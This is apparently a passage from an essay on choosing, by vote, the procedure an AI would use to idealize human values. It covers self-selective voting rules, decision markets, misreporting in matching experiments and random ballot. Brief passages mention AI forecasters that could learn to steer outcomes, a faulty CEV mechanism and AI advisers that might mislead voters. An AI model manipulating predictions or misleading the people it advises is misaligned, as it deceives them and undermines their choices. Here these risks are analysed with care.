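It would be strange, however, to design the vote around such people. Value idealization starts from the idea that someone else's knowledge of where the diamond is should override Fred's request for box A. Designers who accept this will find it hard to explain why Bob's knowledge should not correct Ann's ballot. Their best answer is that Bob can't be trusted to report what he knows, but that doesn't show that Ann's uninformed ranking is what she wants.

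### Voting on voting rules

Economists have studied a related problem in which people rank voting rules by the results they expect. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, calls a rule self-selective if a group that used it to choose between it and rival rules would choose it. Each voter prefers the rule that elects the option she likes better. If two rules elect the same option, we may break her tie in favour of the rule being tested.

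Many familiar rules fail this test. Among the nine voters, plurality voting elects A, while the Borda count elects B by 12 points to 11. Five voters prefer B to A, so they prefer the Borda count. A group that used plurality voting to choose between the two rules would therefore choose the Borda count by 5 votes to 4.

The Borda count can fail in the same way. In an example from *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025), three voters rank four options x, y, z, w and two rank them y, z, w, x. The Borda count elects y by 12 points to 9, and plurality voting elects x. Three of the five voters prefer x to y, so a group that used the Borda count to choose between the two rules would switch to plurality voting.

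Koray proved that, among rules that treat all options alike and adopt a unanimous favourite, only dictatorships always select themselves. To pass his test, a rule must select itself over any finite set of rivals that also treat all options alike. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that the result holds even if the rule faces only one rival at a time. Comparing two rules is closer to how countries choose their voting systems. New Zealand voted to replace first-past-the-post in a 1993 referendum, with 53.6% in favour of the change, and the United Kingdom voted to keep it in 2011, by 67.9%.

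Few rules select themselves. Suppose a rule elects A from a list. For every other option y on the list, some rival rule would have elected y. Because people rank rules by predicted outcomes, a vote between the two rules is a vote between A and y, and the original rule selects itself only if A wins. So A must beat every other option head to head under the same rule. If the rule settles pairs by majority, this is impossible whenever the majorities form a cycle. Arrow's theorem, a result about combining rankings, also rules out every alternative to majority voting except dictatorship.

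As with Gibbard's theorem, restrictions can allow rules other than dictatorship. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that if there is always a Condorcet winner, the Condorcet rule is the only self-selective rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and respects unanimity. *Self-selective social choice functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2008) finds that if a constitution forbids inefficient rules, some rules other than dictatorship select themselves. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) notes that rules biased towards the status quo can also maintain themselves.

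Koray's theorem is about rules that don't use chance, but random ballot can also select another rule over itself. Suppose each of the nine voters values her second choice at 0.9, so they all prefer getting B for certain to the draw. If they used random ballot to decide whether to switch to the Condorcet rule, whoever was drawn would vote to switch.

Testing whether a procedure selects itself works less well for idealization procedures than for voting rules. A voting rule takes rankings and returns an option, so a group can rank voting rules and see whether the rule picks itself. Full information takes a person and returns the values she would hold if she were fully informed. To test whether it selects itself, we would have to ask whether fully informed people would choose it, and the procedure would already have changed those people. A bad procedure could easily pass by leaving people devoted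 to whatever process had produced them.

Koray and Slinko also assume complete information about voters' preferences, which lets everyone see which outcome each rule produces, but nobody can work out what ten thousand years of deliberation would produce. Koray's rules must treat all options alike, whereas an idealization procedure is supposed to favour the values that survive better information.

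The theorem is relevant when the nine voters choose a rule for their own election. If they already know how everyone ranks A, B and C, a preliminary vote on the rule is effectively an earlier vote on those same options.

### Whether the group can obtain honest forecasts

If the forecasts are the difficulty, the designers could collect them separately from the votes and publish a pooled forecast for each procedure before the vote. They would have to give people a reason to forecast honestly.

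A prediction market pays each forecaster according to how much she improves on the previous forecast. Robin Hanson proposed extending the idea to decisions. A decision market has a separate market for each option. The decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the markets for the other options are void.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues explain how a decision market can reward an expert for lying. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets put developer A's chance at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for B. She can instead pretend that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A and she is paid for her better forecast of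 A.

A decision market can strictly reward honest forecasts of every option only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. If an option had no chance, two experts who disagreed only about that option would expect the same payment from any given report, so the market couldn't give each of them a strict reason to report her own view. If every option does have a chance, the market can divide the payment for a forecast about the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. A forecast about an option with a 1% chance then pays a hundred times the usual amount if that option is chosen, which exactly cancels the incentive to steer the decision.

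A group that tries to replace the lottery over people with good forecasts may therefore end up with a lottery over procedures. Even a procedure that everyone expects to be terrible must have some chance of being used, which again violates the premise about efficiency. The group can make that chance very small, but the possible payments then become very large. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes both problems and suggests that experts forecast a proxy for the outcome instead, so that the decision need not be random. For idealization, a proxy might be the result of a small trial of each procedure, if such trials are feasible.

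*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows another way to avoid the lottery. The decision maker can ask a single expert to recommend an option and reward her so that she names the best one. The decision maker then learns which option to take but doesn't get honest forecasts for all of them.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that whatever one gains, another loses. Suppose two forecasters know the same things and one of them is honest. The other can't gain by steering the decision towards a different option, because her honest rival will have forecast that option at least as well as she has. The decision maker can then take the best option. In a small experiment, AI models trained this way didn't learn to influence the outcomes they were predicting. The argument is less useful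 when only Bob knows what A would do, since no rival can forecast A's results as well as he can.

A more basic problem is that Chen and colleagues assume forecasters don't care which option wins, but the nine voters care a great deal. In the example with Ann, Bob gains 0.6 by lying about A, so a payment for accuracy would have to be worth more than that to him to keep him honest. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) examines this kind of conflict and cites evidence that manipulated prices in prediction markets can last for 60 days, especially when few people trade. The designers could compensate forecasters for losing the option they wanted, but they would need to know how strongly each person cares, and the argument for a lottery assumes the designers don't know this.

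The market also works only if people can observe the outcome. Some forecasts about idealization would eventually meet this condition. If the group adopts A, people can later see whether religious traditions survived, though a payment may mean little in a world that a very advanced AI has remade. But people may never be able to observe whether A found what they truly wanted.

Researchers have designed markets that settle without anyone observing an outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these markets give participants an incentive to report truthfully only if they have a common prior, meaning they start from the same assumptions and differ only in their evidence. Voters with different views of human nature don't meet this condition.

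The designers might skip the forecasts and aim directly at the choice informed voters would make. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* constructs mechanisms that never do worse in equilibrium than its no-information benchmark, and that reach a more demanding benchmark in favourable equilibria. The general version relies on buying votes, which the paper calls "a nonstarter in many applications". A version based on majority rule avoids this by assuming that all voters care equally strongly, which may not be true of the nine voters.

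### Peeking at the result

If the nine voters somehow obtained accurate forecasts and all believed them, they would be choosing among results and judging those results by their current values.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about ancient Greeks who build a CEV mechanism and look at its output before putting it into effect. They are horrified by a future without glorious deaths in combat. The mechanism was supposed to protect later generations from the Greeks' mistakes, but the Greeks are now tempted to override it.

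Voting on accurate forecasts would give them the same temptation earlier. If all the Greeks want glorious deaths and the menu includes O, the procedure that leaves values as they are, O may well be everyone's first choice. Random ballot, plurality voting and the Condorcet rule would then all select it. Everyone would have voted honestly, and the group would have chosen not to idealize its values. When people's present values conflict, a voter may prefer a procedure that she expects to convert her opponents and leave her own values alone over O.

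Better forecasts of each procedure's outcome might let a group avoid a lottery, but they also make it easier for people to vote for whichever procedure they expect to favor their present values. Voters who can't predict a procedure's outcome have to judge it as a method, much as the two scientists could agree on how to weigh evidence while they still disagreed about the electron.

Unlike the horrified Greeks, another voter might hear that fully informed people lose interest in glorious death and conclude that it was never worth much. He would be treating the forecast as evidence about what is good, as a friend treats the news that there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. But he will do this only if he already trusts full information, and the vote is meant to find out which procedure people trust.

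Refusing to look at the output is also risky. Yudkowsky also imagines Greeks who virtuously leave it unread, but their mechanism has an error and converts their world into paperclips. As a compromise, he suggests that one person look at the output and answer only "proceed" or "stop". If the answer is "stop", the programmers would receive no other information. He adds that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off after a "stop" answer.

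A group could vote on procedures by their merits as methods, without detailed forecasts, and then let one person veto a catastrophic outcome. That person would still judge the outcome by their present values, though. An ancient Greek, for example, might well consider a peaceful future a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky outlines a check that uses idealized judges to address a different worry, that most people's idealized values might be selfish. The AI would extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and let their idealized versions approve or reject what it had worked out for humanity as a whole. Idealized Greeks might not miss the glorious deaths. But idealized judges would come from the same untested procedure as the result they were checking, so an error in the procedure could corrupt them too.

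## Whether people misreport in practice

The arguments so far assume that voters lie whenever it would help them and tell the truth otherwise. Gibbard's theorem is about whether a lie could ever help a voter, not how often people lie. If few people would lie under plurality voting, the nine voters risk little by using it. Random ballot also offers less than the theorem suggests if many people misreport even when lying can't help them.

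### Honesty under rules that can reward lying

Strategic voting is hard to measure in real elections because a ballot doesn't show what the voter wanted. Counting false ballots would also understate how many people are willing to lie, because it misses those who would lie but have nothing to gain by it. In the nine-voter example, only the two C-first voters can gain by lying under plurality voting when the others are honest, so seven of the nine ballots could be honest even if every voter would lie whenever it helped. To find the share of people who lie when it helps them, a researcher has to know what voters want and how they expect each other to vote.

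Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by paying people more for some results than for others, so that the experimenter knows which results each person should want. Much of this work concerns school places. Under deferred acceptance, a common rule, a computer applies to the schools on each student's list in order, and each school provisionally keeps the best applicants so far. The rule is strategyproof for students. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) compares it with two rules that aren't. The paper starts from the natural hypothesis that more people tell the truth under deferred acceptance, but cites an earlier experiment that found more truth-telling under one of the manipulable rules.

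That result makes sense if people can't see how to exploit a complicated rule. Plurality voting is probably easier to see how to exploit, since most voters have heard that they shouldn't waste a vote on someone who can't win. So we can't infer from the school experiments how many C-first voters would switch to B.

A low rate of lying may also be unfair. *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) describes a key argument for strategyproof school choice, that manipulable rules favour families who know how to manipulate them, and these families tend to be richer. Some institutions accept that risk. Israel's market for medical internships replaced a truthful rule with one that *Too smart for their own good* (Rosenfeld and Hassidim, 2020) calls "almost" truthful but more efficient.

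### Misreporting when lying cannot help

American medical students rank the hospital programmes where they would like to train, and a version of deferred acceptance assigns them to programmes. Rees-Jones and Skowronek recruited 1,714 students from 25 medical schools in 2017, just after the deadline for submitting these rankings. The students then ranked five imaginary programmes, knowing that the algorithm from the real match would assign the places. A place at the best programme paid $50, and places at the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. A student who got no place received $5. Everyone had some chance at every programme, so ranking them in any order other than by payment lowered a student's expected earnings.

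Even so, 23.3% of the students submitted a list that misreported their preferences. Most of them ranked all five programmes but in the wrong order, and the rest left some out. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others. Part of this gap comes from the test scores the experimenters assigned, because students with low scores both earned less and misreported more.

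Students also appear to misreport in real applications, where they have more reason to be careful. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, by Rees-Jones, reports a survey at 23 medical schools in which 17% of students described their own ranking in the real match as untruthful, and 5% gave strategic reasons. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, asked third-year students at one medical school what would affect their rankings. Of the 140 who replied, 63% said that how competitive they thought they were would matter at least moderately, though it shouldn't matter at all under a strategyproof rule.

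Graduate programmes in psychology in Israel also use deferred acceptance. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2020), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found that applicants to these programmes often reported that they would rather not receive funding. Hardly anyone can have meant this, and the organizers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was safe. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* points out that the true rate of misreporting may be much higher, because nobody can detect an applicant who ranks another programme above her favourite. It also finds that surveys underestimate misreporting.

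*The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews several markets and finds that people misreport more if they have lower cognitive ability or expect stronger competition. Rees-Jones and Skowronek could separate the two influences because they assigned the test scores in their experiment at random. Misreporting ranged from 14.0% among students in the second-highest tenth of scores to 28.6% in the second-lowest. Students with weak prospects seem to have concluded that a high ranking for the best programme would be wasted. Giving up on an unlikely option is sensible under plurality voting but a mistake here. If voters do the same under random ballot, supporters of unpopular procedures such as C are the most likely to hurt themselves.

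### Truthful rules that people can see through

Strategyproof rules differ in how easily people can see that honesty is best. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) proposes a test that looks at the first moment when a person must choose between acting honestly and doing something else. Honesty is obviously dominant if its worst possible result from that point is at least as good as the best possible result of the alternative. A rule is obviously strategyproof if honesty passes this test for everyone at every such moment.

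Li proves that these are exactly the cases in which someone who can't reason case by case can still recognize the best strategy. Such a person knows which results might follow each action, but can't work out how the result of each action depends on what the others do.

He tested the idea on serial dictatorship, in which people choose from a set of prizes in order of priority. Groups of four students at Ohio State University played for four cash prizes. In one version, each student learned her priority and submitted a sealed ranking of the prizes. In the other, the students took turns picking a prize from those left. Honest play gives the same result in both versions, but only turn-taking is obviously strategyproof.

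| Share of games that did not end as honest play would | Sealed rankings | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds, prizes up to $1.25 | 36% | 7% |
| One round, prizes up to $15 | 40% | 8% |

The first row comes from 144 students and the second from 404 others. In the single round, a third of the students who submitted sealed rankings got the order wrong, which cost them $2.30 on average. Their most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first. Li found a similar advantage for obviously strategyproof rules in two pairs of auctions.

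Other experiments partly support him. Top trading cycles is a strategyproof rule in which people trade their claims to objects around a circle. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) reports that only 35% of strategies under the sealed version were truthful, and cites earlier figures between 41% and 85%. An obviously strategyproof version, which exists only when people's priorities have a certain structure, did better. Schmelzer's *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (2018) found that random serial dictatorship outperformed top trading cycles, although both are strategyproof. But *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024) reports that an obviously strategyproof rule for rationing a good did not improve performance, so passing Li's test does not guarantee that people will behave as the theory predicts.

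### Whether drawing a ballot passes the test

Whether random ballot is obviously strategyproof depends on when the draw takes place. Consider a C-first voter who is tempted to name B, and who ranks A last:

| Order of events | Worst result if she names C | Best result if she names B | Does honesty pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote, then the group draws a ballot | A | C | No |
| The group draws a voter, then asks her | C | B | Yes |

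If everyone votes before the draw, she might honestly name C and see the group draw an A-first ballot, or she might name B and see the group draw the other C-first ballot. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty, so the rule fails Li's definition. Knowing the odds makes no difference, because the definition treats chance in the same way as other people's choices. If the group draws her before anyone votes, she gets what she names.

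In *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, Pycia and Troyan (2016) draw the same distinction for random serial dictatorship, which they call random priority. It is obviously strategyproof if chance sets the order first, but not if everyone submits a list first. In a vote without ties, random priority amounts to drawing one voter and asking her. They show that in settings without payments, including voting, it is the only rule that is obviously strategyproof, efficient and symmetric between people. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) uses a definition that fits this design well, requiring honesty to be obviously dominant in each of the fixed procedures that chance might select.

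Failing Li's test doesn't necessarily make a rule confusing. A simultaneous majority vote between two options fails it too, since an honest voter may lose and a dishonest one may win, yet few people would find that vote confusing. With sealed ballots and a later draw, a voter only has to remember that her ballot has no effect unless the group draws it. Li's students had a harder problem because they had to consider which prizes others would take first. Random ballot is therefore probably easier to understand than sealed serial dictatorship, though this is an inference from the structure of the two rules, not an experimental result.

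Drawing the voter first means that anyone who learns her name knows whom to bribe or threaten, and that the other eight never get to say what they want. Pycia and Troyan suggest keeping sealed ballots but making them easier to understand by describing them as instructions to a proxy who will act in the simpler game. The ballot could read, "If we draw your ballot, which procedure should the AI use?"

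If the designers allow ties and use random serial dictatorship, it matters more whether voters take turns or submit full rankings in advance. A voter may then have to choose from the options earlier voters have left her, much as Li's students did, and his results support taking turns.

Li also proves that a group can carry out a rule in an obviously strategyproof way exactly when an organizer could run it by making each participant only promises that the participant could catch the organizer breaking. If the group draws a voter before asking for her answer, she will notice if it ignores that answer. A voter who handed in a sealed ballot and sees A win can't tell whether the organizer really drew a ballot that ranked A first. Even if the draw comes first, the other voters can't check that it was fair, so the group should hold it in public.

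Distrust doesn't explain the mistakes in the medical match. In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's experiment, 97.3% of students trusted the organizers to run the algorithm honestly, yet many of them must have misreported.

### A random dictatorship that people could reject

*Mechanisms for Resolving Economic Dilemmas*, Zhang's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, also studies random dictatorship in a bargaining experiment. Two people could fund a joint project that cost 100 tokens. The project was worth either 90 or 30 tokens to each of them, and if their contributions didn't cover the cost, both got nothing.

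The 320 participants bargained in pairs under one of three conditions. In the first, 104 people knew their own value and their partner's, and in the second, another 104 knew only their own. In both conditions, the two members of each pair made offers simultaneously. The remaining 112 also knew only their own value, but a random draw chose one member of each pair to propose how to split the cost, and the other could accept or reject the proposal. Before the draw, each of these 112 people stated how much she would offer if chosen and the most she would agree to pay if not.

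The draw improved the match between what people were willing to pay and what the project was worth to them. For each extra token of value, the most they would accept paying rose by about 0.80 tokens, while offers in the second condition rose by 0.66. The improvement came from the decisions to accept or reject, since offers by people who imagined being drawn rose by only 0.61 tokens. In theory, those offers shouldn't have depended on value at all, because a proposer does best to offer 11 tokens and leave the other person to pay 89.

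Agreement did not rise significantly. When both people valued the project at 90, they agreed about equally often in all three conditions. Mixed pairs agreed less often when they didn't know each other's value, and the draw made no significant difference. The averages suggest why:

| Member of a mixed pair whom the draw selects | Her average offer | Most the other would pay, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
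| Values the project at 90 | 52.6 | 23.8 | 76.4 |
| Values the project at 30 | 15.9 | 72.1 | 88.0 |

Neither total reaches 100. People who valued the project at 90 should have accepted any cost up to 89, but on average they accepted costs only up to about 72. Dislike of unequal deals might explain some of this, but participants' answers to questions about fairness and risk explained little of their behaviour. Zhang also cites a 1991 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, in which random dictatorship reduced inefficiency, although the randomly chosen person tended to take a larger share.

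Random ballot has no such acceptance stage. The drawn voter doesn't have to guess what the others will accept, and the others can't cancel the result by refusing it. Zhang's low agreement rate is therefore no evidence that a drawn ballot would fail to produce a decision. It is more relevant to what happens after the decision. If the eight voters who weren't drawn can obstruct the AI's work, some may do so even when they would be better off cooperating.

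### What carries over to a vote on procedures

None of these studies asked people to choose how an AI should idealize their values, so we can only infer whether the results apply to that choice. But they give little reason to expect that high stakes would make people answer correctly. Li's students made about as many mistakes when he multiplied the prizes by twelve, and some of the applicants in Israel answered incorrectly even though they were deciding on their careers.

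A single vote also gives people no chance to learn. In Li's experiment, the share of sealed games that went wrong fell from 43% in the first five rounds to 29% in the last five, though the fall could be due to chance. The designers could hold practice draws on small questions first, or give clear advice. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that students who had taken advice from the match's own website were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer truthfully, after allowing for other differences. Advice from fellow students made no clear difference. Students chose which advice to seek, so the website's advice may not explain the whole gap.

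Mistakes do less damage under random ballot than under plurality voting. Mistakes in ranking the options below first place have no effect, and a voter who names the wrong procedure shifts only 1/9 of the probability. Under plurality voting, the voter who ranked A first but believed a false rumour changed the winner.

But the experiments may understate how often voters would name the wrong procedure, because they label the options with amounts of money, so participants can easily tell which is better. A voter may understand that she should name her favourite procedure and still not know whether that is full information or long deliberation. Li stresses that his test does not account for this kind of difficulty, since even a multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to give the right answers.

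AI advisers could change the comparison between rules. A C-first voter who lacks the time or skill to work out whether to switch to B could ask an AI system to study the polls and advise her. Evidence that people often miss chances to lie would then be a poor guide to how they would vote. The weaker guarantees that depend on voters not knowing how others will vote would also become less reliable. Under random ballot, no lie by a single voter can help her, so her adviser can tell her to name her favourite. The adviser could still mislead her about what each procedure would do, which a strategyproof rule doesn't prevent.
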